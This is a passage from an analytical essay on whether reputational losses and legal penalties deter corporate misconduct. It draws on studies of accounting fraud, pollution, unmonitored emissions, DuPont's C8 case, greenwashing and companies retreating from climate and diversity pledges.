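Suppose the company could gain 10 by cheating, the chance of exposure is 30%, and the law imposes no penalty. If exposure would cost it trade worth 50, its expected loss from cheating is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so it stays honest. If the victims are outsiders and the company's customers hardly care, so that the lost trade L is only 5, the expected loss falls to 1.5. The fine must then exceed 10 ÷ 0.3 − 5, or about 28, to deter the company. The table gives the smallest fine that would deter it at other chances of exposure.

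| Chance of exposure | Fine needed if L = 50 | Fine needed if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | about 12 |
| 30% | none | about 28 |
| 10% | 50 | 95 |

If a legislature sets the fine at 30 because it believes inspectors catch three offenders in ten, but they catch only one in ten, this company will cheat outsiders and pay the occasional fine. When exposure is that unlikely, the threat of losing trade worth 50 is no longer enough to protect customers without help from the law.

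The condition describes a company with no moral commitment, where v is zero in the rule v + xR ≥ c. A smaller threat would deter a company that put some value on honesty for its own sake. The condition also assumes that whoever decides to cheat bears the loss, which is often untrue in a large company.

### What false accounts cost

Karpoff illustrates his way of measuring L with Xerox, the maker of photocopiers, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, accused in 2002 of inflating its earnings. News of the misconduct took about $5.0 billion off the company's market value. Some of that was no punishment, because investors were only correcting a price that false figures had raised. Karpoff puts this part at $1.139 billion. Legal penalties account for another $0.523 billion. He attributes the rest, about $3.33 billion, to customers, lenders and others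 offering Xerox worse terms from then on. (In his running text Karpoff prints $1.039 billion for the first part, but only the $1.139 billion in his figure agrees with his totals.)

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) applied the same subtraction to false accounting in general. They collected all 585 enforcement actions that the SEC and the Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002 over companies' books and financial controls. For each company, they added up the falls in its share price, relative to the market, on every day with news of the case, from the first sign of trouble to the final settlement. The first news alone, often the company's own admission of an irregularity, cut the share price by an average of 25% in a day. For the 384 companies with complete data, the total fall averaged 38% of market value.

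| Part of the loss | Xerox | 384 companies together |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of inflated value | $1.139 billion (23%) | $37.4 billion (24.5%) |
| Legal penalties | $0.523 billion (10%) | $13.6 billion (8.8%) |
| Reputational loss | about $3.33 billion (67%) | $101.5 billion (66.6%) |
| Total | about $5.0 billion | $152.5 billion |

The reputational loss was about seven and a half times the legal penalties. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies, and the median fine was $890,000, so someone who looked only at the fines would think false accounting went almost unpunished.

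The reputational loss is whatever remains after the subtraction, so it includes everything the researchers did not count separately. Karpoff and his co-authors knowingly included the time managers spend on an investigation and the cost of new financial controls, neither of which has much to do with trust. For 78 of the 384 companies, the subtraction left no reputational loss. The overall result is robust, though. The researchers estimated how far false figures had inflated a company's shares by multiplying its largest write-off by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. When they made that ratio 50% larger, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties.

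The losses also differed between companies roughly as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. Companies that spent money on research, or whose assets were largely intangible, lost a larger share of their value through reputation, though the differences were only weakly significant. These companies depend heavily on promises that can't be fully written into a contract, such as a software firm's promise to keep its product working for years.

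Karpoff and colleagues also report the losses per dollar of inflated value. When the fraud was exposed, a company lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. If a fraud that stays hidden is worth a full dollar to the company, the company loses money on average when the chance of exposure is above about one in four. If it faced only legal penalties, the chance would have to be nearly three in four.

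Nobody knows the real chance that accounting fraud leads to enforcement action. Karpoff and his co-authors very roughly estimate it at 40% by dividing the number of enforcement actions by the number of companies that restated their accounts over the same years. If half of the restatements were innocent corrections, the figure doubles to 80%. But undiscovered frauds don't lead to restatements, so the true chance could be well below either number.

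Shareholders bear these losses, and some of them were victims of the fraud because they bought at the inflated price. The executive who falsified the figures may have collected several bonuses by the time the fraud is exposed. In a companion paper, the same researchers report that individual managers also face substantial penalties. Still, an executive who expects to leave before the truth comes out has a smaller L than the company.

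### Harm to outsiders

A company that pollutes a river usually harms people who buy nothing from it. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The fishermen downstream suffer, but the company's customers have no direct reason to buy less if the plating is as good as before.

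The same paper sets out reasonable arguments for expecting reputation to punish polluters anyway. Customers who learn that a company has dumped waste or falsified documents may start to doubt its products. Employees and suppliers who care about the environment may ask for better terms. A waste incineration company with a bad record may struggle to find a site for its next plant, because it needs the consent of people who aren't its customers. Each of these effects would add to L.

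The 1999 paper covered 283 environmental violations that the *Wall Street Journal* reported between 1980 and 1991. Share prices fell by an average of 1.58% when the first report contained an allegation and 1.92% when it contained a charge or lawsuit. These losses were about the size of the legal penalties, which leaves little to attribute to reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, reached the same result with a larger sample. They concluded that legal and regulatory penalties discipline polluters and that reputation largely does not.

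The asset manager Mirova gives the main figures in a summary of the 2005 paper. The sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. Share values fell by 1.69% on average when an allegation was first reported. In the cases with penalty data, the average fall was only 0.62% of market value, while the legal penalties came to 2.26%. If news of the violation had also driven away trade, shares should have fallen by more than the penalties. Karpoff and his co-authors then left out the cases that first became public at settlement. In the remaining cases, about a fifth of the fall looked reputational, but that portion was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The companies whose shares fell furthest later paid the largest fines or damages. The type of harm made no difference, which counts against the idea that investors were reacting to the damage itself.

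Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 analysis and confirmed its result, then applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less after these than after the earlier ones, and reputational losses were again insignificant on average. The check was not fully independent, because Wehrly also co-wrote the 2005 paper. They also found that the average legal penalty had risen over time but had shrunk relative to the companies' market value. If larger companies also save more by breaking environmental rules, the legal penalties that seem to be polluters' only deterrent have become weaker.

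The contrast between pollution and accounting fraud might have some other cause, however. Factories that leak chemicals may belong to different industries from companies that falsify their accounts, and an accidental spill may seem more forgivable than a lie. A study of British financial regulation avoids much of this problem, because the same authorities punished both kinds of wrong, mostly in the same industry. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) examined penalties that the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange announced between 2001 and 2011. The authorities then normally announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the fine. Investors usually learned of the offence and the fine on the same day, so the researchers did not have to guess what fine investors expected.

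The sample includes 40 of 341 announcements, leaving out individuals, unlisted companies, and cases that had leaked or coincided with other news about the company. In 26 cases the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products, advertising misleadingly or telling the market important news too late. In the other 14 it had wronged outsiders, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering or failing to report its trades properly.

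Over the three days around the announcement, companies that had wronged customers or investors lost 2.62% of their value. Those that had wronged outsiders gained 0.24%, which was not statistically different from zero. Fines were slightly higher in the cases with outside victims (0.19% of market value, against 0.13%), so they do not explain the difference. Across all cases, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. Armour and colleagues suggest that the small gain could reflect investors' relief, if they had feared that the company was mistreating its customers and learned that the offence was something else.

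Fourteen cases is a small number, and judging by the spread of the results, the data could not rule out a true loss of around 2% for wrongs against outsiders. The loss for wrongs against customers also becomes less certain when the researchers add back the cases they had excluded, and falls to 1.32% in the widest sample. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant in the main sample, and it is consistent with the American work on pollution.

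Misconduct towards counterparties does not always lead to losses this large, either. Armour and his co-authors cite a large study of American corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017), which found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had, perhaps because the sample included less serious suits. France's financial regulator, like Britain's at the time, announces a case only once, but French share prices have reacted much more mildly to its sanctions. The French authorities had a reputation for leniency, and investors may learn little about a company from a regulator they do not take seriously.

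### Why only some victims can punish

When customers leave a company that has cheated them, or suppliers ask it to pay in advance, they are mostly protecting themselves from losing money. Thousands of strangers can therefore impose a heavy penalty without organising or even being angry.

The fishermen do no business with the electroplater, so they have none to withdraw. Its customers could withdraw theirs on the fishermen's behalf, but each would have to find another supplier, perhaps a more expensive one, and would gain nothing. One customer's departure would hardly affect the company, so even customers who sympathise with the fishermen have a reason to leave the boycott to others. The same applies to other harms that fall on outsiders, including some that people fear from AI systems.

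News of wrongdoing matters to a company's counterparties if it changes how they themselves expect to be treated, which can happen even when the victims are other people. FMC, one of the companies in the 1999 sample, was indicted in 1980 for giving the Environmental Protection Agency false data about how much carbon tetrachloride, a toxic solvent, it had released into a river in West Virginia. The victims of the pollution were the people who lived along the river, but a lender might reasonably wonder whether a company that gives false figures to a regulator also gives them to its bank. Victims can also be counterparties, as in a small town where the families who breathe a factory's smoke also work there. Such cases may explain some of the reputational losses of individual polluters, though they have been too rare or too mild to show up clearly in the average.

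A law meant to deter both kinds of wrong therefore has to treat them differently. Karpoff and his co-authors refer to the economist Gary Becker's principle that the expected penalty for an offence, legal and reputational together, should equal the harm it does to society. Suppose the electroplater does 40 of damage to the fishermen, with the same 30% chance of exposure and an L of 5. The right fine is then 40 ÷ 0.3 − 5, or about 128. For a fraud that did customers the same damage and had an L of 50, it would be about 83.

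The United States Sentencing Commission seems to have reasoned in a similar way. Its 1991 guidelines for sentencing companies left out environmental crimes, and nearly all the proposals it later considered would have set higher fines for them than for other business crimes. Karpoff and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if pollution does relatively little damage to a company's reputation. Armour, Mayer and Polo likewise argue, in a column for the economics site VoxEU, that regulators should penalise wrongs against outsiders much more heavily than wrongs against customers or investors.

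Practice has often fallen short of this. The average administrative fine for an environmental violation in the United States was $10,181 in 1995. Courts imposed much larger sums on the listed companies in the 1999 sample, where the median fine or damage award was $600,000 and the mean was $9.43 million. Clean-up orders often cost even more. But Karpoff and his co-authors could explain very little of why some companies paid more than others, which makes it hard for a company to estimate F in advance. Higher fines can also waste money, because companies that fear them may spend more on avoiding violations than the violations would have cost anyone.

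### Employees and investors who care

Employees and investors are also counterparties, so a company that harms only strangers can still lose money if its employees or investors care about those strangers. An engineer who refuses to work for a polluter, or agrees only for higher pay, adds to L just as a departing customer does. In principle the share-price studies already count such losses, because investors who expect recruitment to become harder will pay less for the shares, but they miss any losses that investors fail to foresee.

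Some recent evidence suggests that studies of share prices in the three days around an announcement miss some of the damage to a company's reputation. Research on penalties against listed American companies has found that revenue declines over the following years, although share prices hardly move when the penalty becomes public. Customers and staff may leave too slowly for the three-day studies to detect. The decline could have another cause, though, since a company with ageing plants may have both more violations and worse prospects.

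The evidence on investors is more plentiful and more disputed. Flammer (2013) found that American share prices rise when companies announce environmentally friendly initiatives and fall on news of harmful behaviour. More recent work finds that shares drop after environmental penalties, and drop furthest when investors had thought of the company as responsible. Companies with a good environmental reputation may therefore have more to lose, which would give them a reason to protect it. Karpoff and his colleagues also found that shares fall on bad environmental news, but the fall is evidence of a reputational loss only if it exceeds the expected fines and clean-up costs.

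Investors could also reward good conduct by lending on better terms. Cheng and colleagues (2014) reported that companies with better CSR have easier access to finance, and other researchers have relied heavily on this finding. King (2025), in *Does corporate social responsibility increase access to finance?*, calls it unsound because the study's method limits what anyone can infer from its results. Ioannou and Serafeim (2015) reported that financial analysts' attitudes towards companies with high CSR ratings changed over the years. King and Saraf tried to reproduce that result in 2025 and found no such change, according to FORRT's online atlas of replications.

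The data in the 2005 pollution study end in 2000, before social media, compulsory sustainability reports and the spread of responsible investing. Mirova suggests that these changes may have made investors more sensitive to pollution, which is plausible, but Brady and his co-authors used newer data and still found no significant reputational loss on average.

### Whether good conduct pays in general

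Ethical conduct could be profitable in ways besides avoiding scandal. A company might gain from loyal customers, willing staff and the goodwill of its neighbours, even if nobody ever accuses it of wrongdoing.

Researchers have looked for a link between CSR and profit since the early 1970s. Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh combined 251 of their results in a 2009 meta-analysis. The average correlation between companies' social and financial performance was positive but small, at about 0.13, so differences in social performance were associated with less than 2% of the variation in financial performance. The link was among the strongest for misdeeds that had become public, which is consistent with Karpoff's findings on fraud. The small overall correlation is reassuring for managers who want to do good, since it gives little sign that CSR ruins companies, but it gives managers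 who want only profit little reason to take up CSR.

Even a small correlation may exaggerate the effect of CSR on profit, because successful companies can afford more CSR. A paint manufacturer with a popular new product may spend some of the extra money on a local school. Comparing it with a struggling rival that gives nothing could suggest that generosity raises profit, even though the donation did not increase sales. Good management could also produce both CSR and profit, if executives who run a company carefully also treat its workers well.

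One way to deal with this is to compare companies that are alike except in their conduct. In an influential 2014 article, Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim matched companies with strong sustainability policies to similar companies without them and reported that the first group had higher stock returns and better accounting results. In *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?* (2024), King tried to replicate the study and concluded that its evidence was too weak to support its claims about financial performance. The article reported a close match for 98% of the sustainable companies, but King, following the published criteria, could match fewer than 15%. Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim's *Erratum* (2025) corrects the article, which had described a result about stock returns as statistically significant when it was not.

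Researchers also have to decide which companies to include, which differences between them to adjust for and how to measure good conduct, and each choice can change the result. Berchicci and King (2022), in *Building knowledge by mapping model uncertainty in six studies*, propose that researchers show how a result varies across the reasonable choices instead of reporting a single result. A reader who knows only that a study found CSR profitable can't tell how many other reasonable analyses of the same data would give the same result.

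Caroline Flammer's 2015 study of shareholder votes is the best-known attempt to isolate the effect of CSR. Shareholders in American companies can propose policies, such as a report on emissions or a rule against discrimination, and vote on them at the annual meeting. A company where such a proposal wins 51% of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49%, since a few votes either way are largely a matter of chance, so any sudden difference in their later results is probably due to the proposal. Flammer found that shares in companies where the proposal narrowly passed rose by about 0.9% on the day of the vote, relative to those where it narrowly failed. The votes are not binding, and passing made a company about 52 percentage points more likely to adopt the proposal, so she estimated that adopting one raised a company's value by about 1.8%. Labour productivity and sales growth also rose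 afterwards, which suggests that employees and customers responded.

Flammer's comparison deals well with the problem that rich companies can afford more CSR, but it depends on a small number of unusual cases, because shareholders rarely give CSR proposals close to half their votes. Those cases are also likely to be more promising than most, since many shareholders vote for a proposal because they expect it to be profitable. A proposal to clean the air for neighbours who buy nothing from the company would be far less likely to get half the votes, so the comparison cannot show whether it would be profitable.

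## How companies behave unobserved, and when public pressure reverses

How a company behaves when nobody is checking matters a lot to people who buy nothing from it. Researchers can study this behavior where checks lapse at known times.

### Air on unmonitored days

American law limits particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges each county by readings from fixed monitoring sites. A site costs about $41,000 a year to run every day and about $21,000 to run every sixth day. The EPA therefore lets many sites sample every sixth day and publishes the dates before the year begins.

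In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou compared air pollution on days when monitors took samples with pollution on the five days in between. He used data from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 every morning and estimates particle levels from how much sunlight the air blocks. Across 1,193 sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013, pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

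The monitoring schedule is the likely cause, since weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around sites that sample every day, and the gap disappeared around 490 sites after they closed. He also found no gap around more than 800 monitors for hazardous air pollutants, most of which follow the same six-day calendar but have no legal limit to enforce.

The gap was more than 7% when a county's fine-particle reading in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. After the sites closed, pollution rose on what had been sampling days and hardly changed on the others. Somebody had apparently been cutting pollution on sampling days when the county was at risk of failing, without polluting more on the other days to compensate.

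Local governments, rather than companies, may have been responsible for the cleaner air on sampling days. The penalties fall first on counties and states, which may lose federal highway money and must impose stricter permits on their factories. Zou found that cities were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a sampling day. Local officials also have last month's readings, which factories usually lack. But large gaps between sampling days and other days were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily move work from one day to another. Some factories probably did adjust their output, but the satellite data cannot show whether they did so on their own or because an official called them.

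Zou's result is limited evidence about corporate motives. The small gap of 1.6% does not show that companies were behaving ethically, since many plants cannot cheaply change their output for one day in six, and they need permits on all six. I find the comparison with the hazardous-pollutant monitors more informative. Those monitors also produce readings that could embarrass a polluter, but nobody seems to have cleaned up for them, whereas people did adjust to the schedule where a legal penalty depended on it.

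### Oil discharges after sunset

Ship crews are supposed to burn oily waste on board or hand it over in port, but some pump it into the sea. Dutch Coast Guard aircraft can detect the slicks by radar at any hour, but at night observers on the plane cannot confirm them by eye, so a defendant can contest the evidence in court.

For *Temporal displacement of environmental crime* (2017), Ben Vollaard, an economist at Tilburg University, used data from surveillance flights over the Dutch part of the North Sea from 1992 to 2011 to study illegal discharges from ships. He found that discharges increased suddenly after sunset throughout the year. This suggests evasion, because an increase caused by crews' work schedules would come at the same hour in June and December.

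The number of discharges was modest. In the 2015 version of the paper, Vollaard found the shift to night only after 1999, when the rules were tighter and total discharges had already fallen considerably. He draws the encouraging conclusion that even a tiny chance of being caught and a mild punishment can change behaviour a great deal. Ships still dumped a lot of oil. McDaid's *Half a million liters of oil dumped annually in North Sea* takes its headline figure from a 20-year study for the Dutch police academy, which also found that ships did most of their dumping at night.

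A crew that waits until dark to dump waste shows that it values a clean sea at less than the cost of legal disposal, and that only the risk of conviction restrains it by day. Reputation probably matters little here. *Legal and Extralegal Enforcement of Pollution by Seagoing Vessels* (2015) notes that the press covers few such incidents and that shipping companies have no contact with the final consumer. But the engineer who opens the valve may be saving himself trouble against the owner's orders, in which case the discharge is better evidence of how the crew is supervised than of the company's motive. Vollaard's data also cannot identify the ships that did not dump at all. Some of their owners may be morally committed, and others may just have had better equipment.

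### DuPont and C8

Internal documents can show what a company's managers thought when outsiders weren't watching. The American chemical company DuPont used a substance it called C8, now better known as PFOA, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. From 1951 its Washington Works plant in West Virginia released C8 into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) reconstructed the company's choices from thousands of documents that later lawsuits uncovered.

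By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical does not break down and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with C8 while pregnant, and two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the plant's neighbours. In 1984 it had employees quietly collect tap water from the surrounding area, and they found C8 in it.

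In May 1984 the heads of nine DuPont business units met to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it and pay for equipment to reduce emissions, or continue as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives chose to continue as before, and the company then more than doubled production.

The second option, an incinerator, would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, according to the memo from the meeting. Shapira and Zingales value that at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimate that carrying on would cause at least $369 million in harm to health, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. The Teflon profits at stake were worth about $1.1 billion.

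Shapira and Zingales then ask what DuPont should have expected to pay if caught. It eventually paid more than $1.1 billion, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Because money due decades later is worth much less today, they discount the payments at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. The $670 million settlement of 2017 is then worth about $31 million in 1984 and the roughly $470 million of 2005 about $66 million, for a total of about $100 million. In the condition p(L + F) > G, F is therefore $100 million and G, the saving from not buying the incinerator, is $18.8 million. With no lost trade (L = 0), a company that cares only about money will buy the incinerator when it puts p, the chance of being caught, above about 19%. Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's managers can hardly have put the chance that high, so polluting may well have been the best decision for shareholders.

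They argue that the probability was low because four unlikely things had to happen. The victims found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew where to look. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails before they understood that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And Bilott's team used settlement money to collect blood samples and health histories from tens of thousands of residents, which let scientists link C8 to disease. Even if each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

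This reasoning underestimates the chance of exposure because it considers only the four events that led to DuPont being caught. An employee could also have gone to the newspapers, or 3M could have disclosed what it knew. Better support comes from an EPA amnesty in 1991, which let chemical companies report risks late without facing the full penalties. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Concealment was evidently common, and companies usually got away with it. If managers had also expected to lose $100 million in trade, the break-even chance would have fallen to about 9%, though the share-price studies of polluters suggest that such losses are usually small.

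DuPont's decision not to buy the incinerator puts an upper limit on what it was willing to pay to protect its neighbours, whatever risk its managers thought they faced. If they saw no risk, the limit is $18.8 million, or about $270 for each of the 70,000 people, because a company willing to pay that much to keep C8 out of its neighbours' water would have bought the incinerator. If they thought the risk was 10%, the limit falls to $8.8 million.

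How much we can infer about their morals from this depends on what they believed. The 1984 memo records a consensus that C8 posed no health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure, and Shapira and Zingales say the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. They describe real uncertainty, which the company chose not to reduce. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid creating a paper trail. Managers who were confident that the chemical was harmless would have had less reason to put off the study or avoid written records.

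DuPont was much more careful with its own workers. Before 1984 it had set strict exposure limits for them, and the executives heard at the meeting that exposure was within those limits. The memo contains no such assurance about the community. This is what one would expect from a company that protects the people it deals with and neglects outsiders, although employers also have clearer legal duties to their staff.

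The executives themselves had little to fear. By 2003, when the press became interested, 19 of the 29 people who had sat on the board in 1984 had died or retired, and Shapira and Zingales found no coverage linking the other ten to C8. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, wrote a well-received book on sustainable business and later chaired Bank of America and Shell. Regulators had little information, because the 1976 law on toxic substances presumed that chemicals already in use were safe and relied on companies to report any dangers. The neighbours, who were best placed to complain, lived in a town where DuPont was the largest employer. The farming family whose lawsuit exposed the pollution was shunned in its own church.

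One case can't show how often companies behave this way, and Shapira and Zingales don't claim it can. They chose DuPont because its good reputation and long-term outlook made it an unlikely offender.

### Selling the polluting plant

A company under pressure over a dirty factory can clean it up, close it or sell it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, measured pressure with an index that includes coverage by environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating agencies, ownership by pension funds, and recent environmental incidents. When the index rose by one standard deviation, a typical step up in pressure, the likelihood of a sale rose by 54% relative to its usual level. The likelihood of closures or clean-up efforts rose by only 9% to 31%.

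They then followed 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. The buyers tended to face less public scrutiny. Compared with sellers, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately owned, 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating, and 5.4 points more likely to have their headquarters in a Republican county. After the sales, pollution at the plants changed no more than it did at plants that were not sold, and the combined pollution of buyers and sellers did not fall.

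The sellers' environmental ratings still rose by 160% on average, and the yearly chance that the EPA would take enforcement action against them fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 7%. The rise in ratings may be less dramatic than it sounds, since an earlier version of the paper put it at about a quarter of the normal spread in ratings between companies. Sellers also talked more about their environmental policies on calls with investors after a sale. Many had supply contracts or joint ventures with the buyer, or formed them afterwards, so they could keep using the plant's output.

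A principled company might also sell a dirty plant. Its directors might think it wrong to own one even if someone else will run it the same way, as a pacifist might sell shares in an arms manufacturer. But such a company would probably not keep buying from the plant, and it would have no reason to sell more readily when its ownership was dispersed and its structure complicated, as Duchin and colleagues found sellers did. They conclude that the sales are consistent with greenwashing, which doesn't imply that every seller meant to deceive.

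The sales also suggest that public scrutiny had not been holding down these plants' emissions. The plants moved from owners with many observers to owners with few, yet their emissions did not rise on average. They probably emitted what their permits and equipment allowed under either owner.

### Banks and the climate alliances

In the early 2020s, investors, campaigners and many politicians praised companies for promises on climate and diversity. By 2024, a large part of the American public and most Republican politicians were attacking the same promises. A company that had made them to improve its reputation now had a reason to drop them, and even a committed company had a reason to talk about them less.

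The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, asked its members to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. Between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, the six largest American banks left: Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left its industry's equivalent body two days later, and that body suspended its work within the week. HSBC and Barclays left the banking alliance in the summer of 2025, and the alliance closed as a membership organisation in October.

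All six banks left the alliance within about a month, but this doesn't prove that they lacked moral commitment, because legal risk had also increased. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three had broken competition law by using their shareholdings to reduce coal production. Competition law is mainly concerned with rivals acting together, so a bank could keep its own policy of lending less to coal companies at much lower legal risk outside an alliance. A committed bank might therefore have left too, and several of the six said on leaving that they were keeping their climate goals.

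Banks' own climate targets are a better guide to their commitment than their membership in climate alliances. In February 2025 Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050. Fear of a competition suit explains that decision much less well than it explains leaving an alliance, because the bank was free to pursue the goal alone.

It is also unclear how much the banks had been doing as members. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez compared European lending by banks with and without such climate commitments. The committed banks did not cut their lending to high-emission sectors any more than the others did, and their borrowers were no more likely to reduce emissions. If that was true of the American members too, keeping the promise had required little of them, and they gave it up soon after it became a burden, as a company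 with only a slight commitment would.

### Diversity programmes

The retreat from diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes involved many more companies. These programmes include hiring targets, staff training, support for minority-owned suppliers and participation in outside rankings. In early 2025 the *Financial Times* looked at about 400 large American companies that had published annual reports since the November 2024 election, and found that roughly nine in ten had cut at least some references to DEI. Those cuts were to the wording of reports, which lawyers read closely, and a company can delete a paragraph and leave the programme running.

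Two legal changes make it harder to infer a company's motives from its decision to drop a DEI programme. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, which encouraged lawsuits against employers although the ruling did not cover them. On 21 January 2025 President Trump signed an order that requires federal contractors to certify that they run no DEI programmes that break anti-discrimination law. A false certification can expose a company to triple damages. A company that valued its programme highly might still drop it if its lawyers thought the legal risk was too great, particularly since it was unclear exactly which programmes the government would consider illegal.

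The dates give some evidence of motive. Tractor Supply, John Deere, Harley-Davidson, Lowe's and Ford all cut back between June and August 2024, before the election and the order, while online activists were threatening them with boycotts by conservative customers. The 2023 ruling may have worried some of these companies, but it was a year old by then and the campaigns were new, so customer pressure seems the likelier cause. Target's motive is harder to determine because it announced its changes three days after the order, when it faced both legal and political pressure to make them.

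Managers may also have changed their minds. A company that decides its compulsory training does nothing for the people it was meant to help can drop it without caring any less about fairness. But one would then expect the company to replace the training, and not to notice the problem only in the week of a boycott. Google's removal in February 2025 of its pledge not to build AI for weapons is similarly hard to interpret, because the company may have changed its view or may have been responding to different outside pressure.

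Some companies kept their diversity programmes. Costco's board opposed a shareholder proposal that criticised its diversity policy as a financial risk, and in January 2025 shareholders rejected the proposal with more than 98% of the vote. Days later, 19 Republican state attorneys general wrote to Costco asking it to drop the policy, but it did not. Apple's shareholders rejected a similar proposal in February with about 97% of the vote, although its chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company might have to make changes as the law developed.

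Costco publicly kept its diversity policy at some legal risk, which is better evidence of commitment than anything it said while such policies were popular. But its board also argued that a diverse staff helps it attract employees and choose merchandise that customers like. Dropping these programmes could also damage a company's reputation. Target faced a boycott from customers who were angry that it had retreated, and its comparable sales fell 3.8% in the following quarter, which the company attributed partly to the reaction. A retailer whose customers mostly approve of diversity policies might therefore keep them to protect its reputation, just as one with conservative rural customers drops them.

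### Greenhushing

Some companies continue their environmental work but stop talking about it. This deliberate under-reporting is called greenhushing, and it predates the recent backlash. Xavier Font, Islam Elgammal and Ian Lamond (2017) compared sustainability audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with the businesses' websites. The owners publicised only about 30% of what they were doing, partly because they thought guests on holiday did not want to be lectured. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies with climate targets, and nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise those targets beyond what was required.

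Unpublicized spending of this kind suggests commitment, since it earns no praise. The Peak District study is useful because the audits recorded what the owners did, whereas South Pole relied on what companies said about themselves. A company can also miss a target without embarrassment if nobody outside knows about it.

A company can also stay silent out of self-interest. If it makes no environmental claims, it cannot be sued for false ones, and it avoids a quarrel with customers on either side of the issue. Many of the environmental measures it keeps may also pay for themselves, as when a hotel insulates its roof and lowers its heating bill.

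## The gap between a company's reputation and its conduct

The Peak District owners did more for the environment than they told their guests, whereas critics usually accuse companies of promising more than they do. Reputation can discipline a company only if outsiders' beliefs about it reflect its conduct, so anyone who relies on reputation needs to know how wide the gap is and why outsiders fail to notice it.

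### Adopting a policy without following it

A company can fail to follow its own policy without anyone deciding to break it. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that societies hold shared ideas of what a proper organisation looks like, such as having a personnel department and a safety officer. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the new department helps with the work. Because the required structures may get in the way of the work, organisations loosen the connection between the two and rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. This is called decoupling, where a company formally adopts a policy without changing its daily practice.

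Suppose a clothing retailer adopts a code that forbids its suppliers to work people more than 60 hours a week. Its buyers still earn bonuses for low prices and quick deliveries, so they keep placing late orders that a factory can fill only with overtime. The ethics department sends out questionnaires, and the factories tick the right boxes. The retailer truthfully states in its annual report that it has a code and surveys its suppliers.

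Nobody in this example needs to have lied. The retailer's head of ethics may believe in the code, and the buyers may never have read it. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, as Volkswagen did when it sold diesel cars as clean although its engineers had written software that cut emissions only during official tests.

Decoupling also differs from honest failure. If the retailer had ordered earlier and paid more, and the factories had still falsified their timesheets, it would have changed its practice but missed its goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, add an intermediate case, in which a company carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does little for its supposed purpose. To tell these cases apart, an outsider has to look at budgets, bonuses and who has the power to stop an order, because counting broken promises does not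 distinguish them.

Greenwashing means making environmental claims that a company's conduct does not support, and it can result from lying or decoupling. A company can also greenwash using only true statements, for example by publicising its one clean factory and leaving out the other nine.

### Companies that publish CSR reports

A corporate social responsibility (CSR) report might be a credible signal of good conduct, since a company with a bad record would have little to put in it and would risk contradiction. Such a company might also publish one to repair its reputation. Reitmaier, Schultze and Vollmer (2024) tested both explanations in *Corporate responsibility and corporate misbehavior*, using 487 of the world's largest companies between 2003 and 2013, when most such reports were voluntary. They measured misconduct with a British database that summarises critical news reports and campaigners'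 allegations from around the world. They counted only cases that breached the United Nations Global Compact, a set of ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption.

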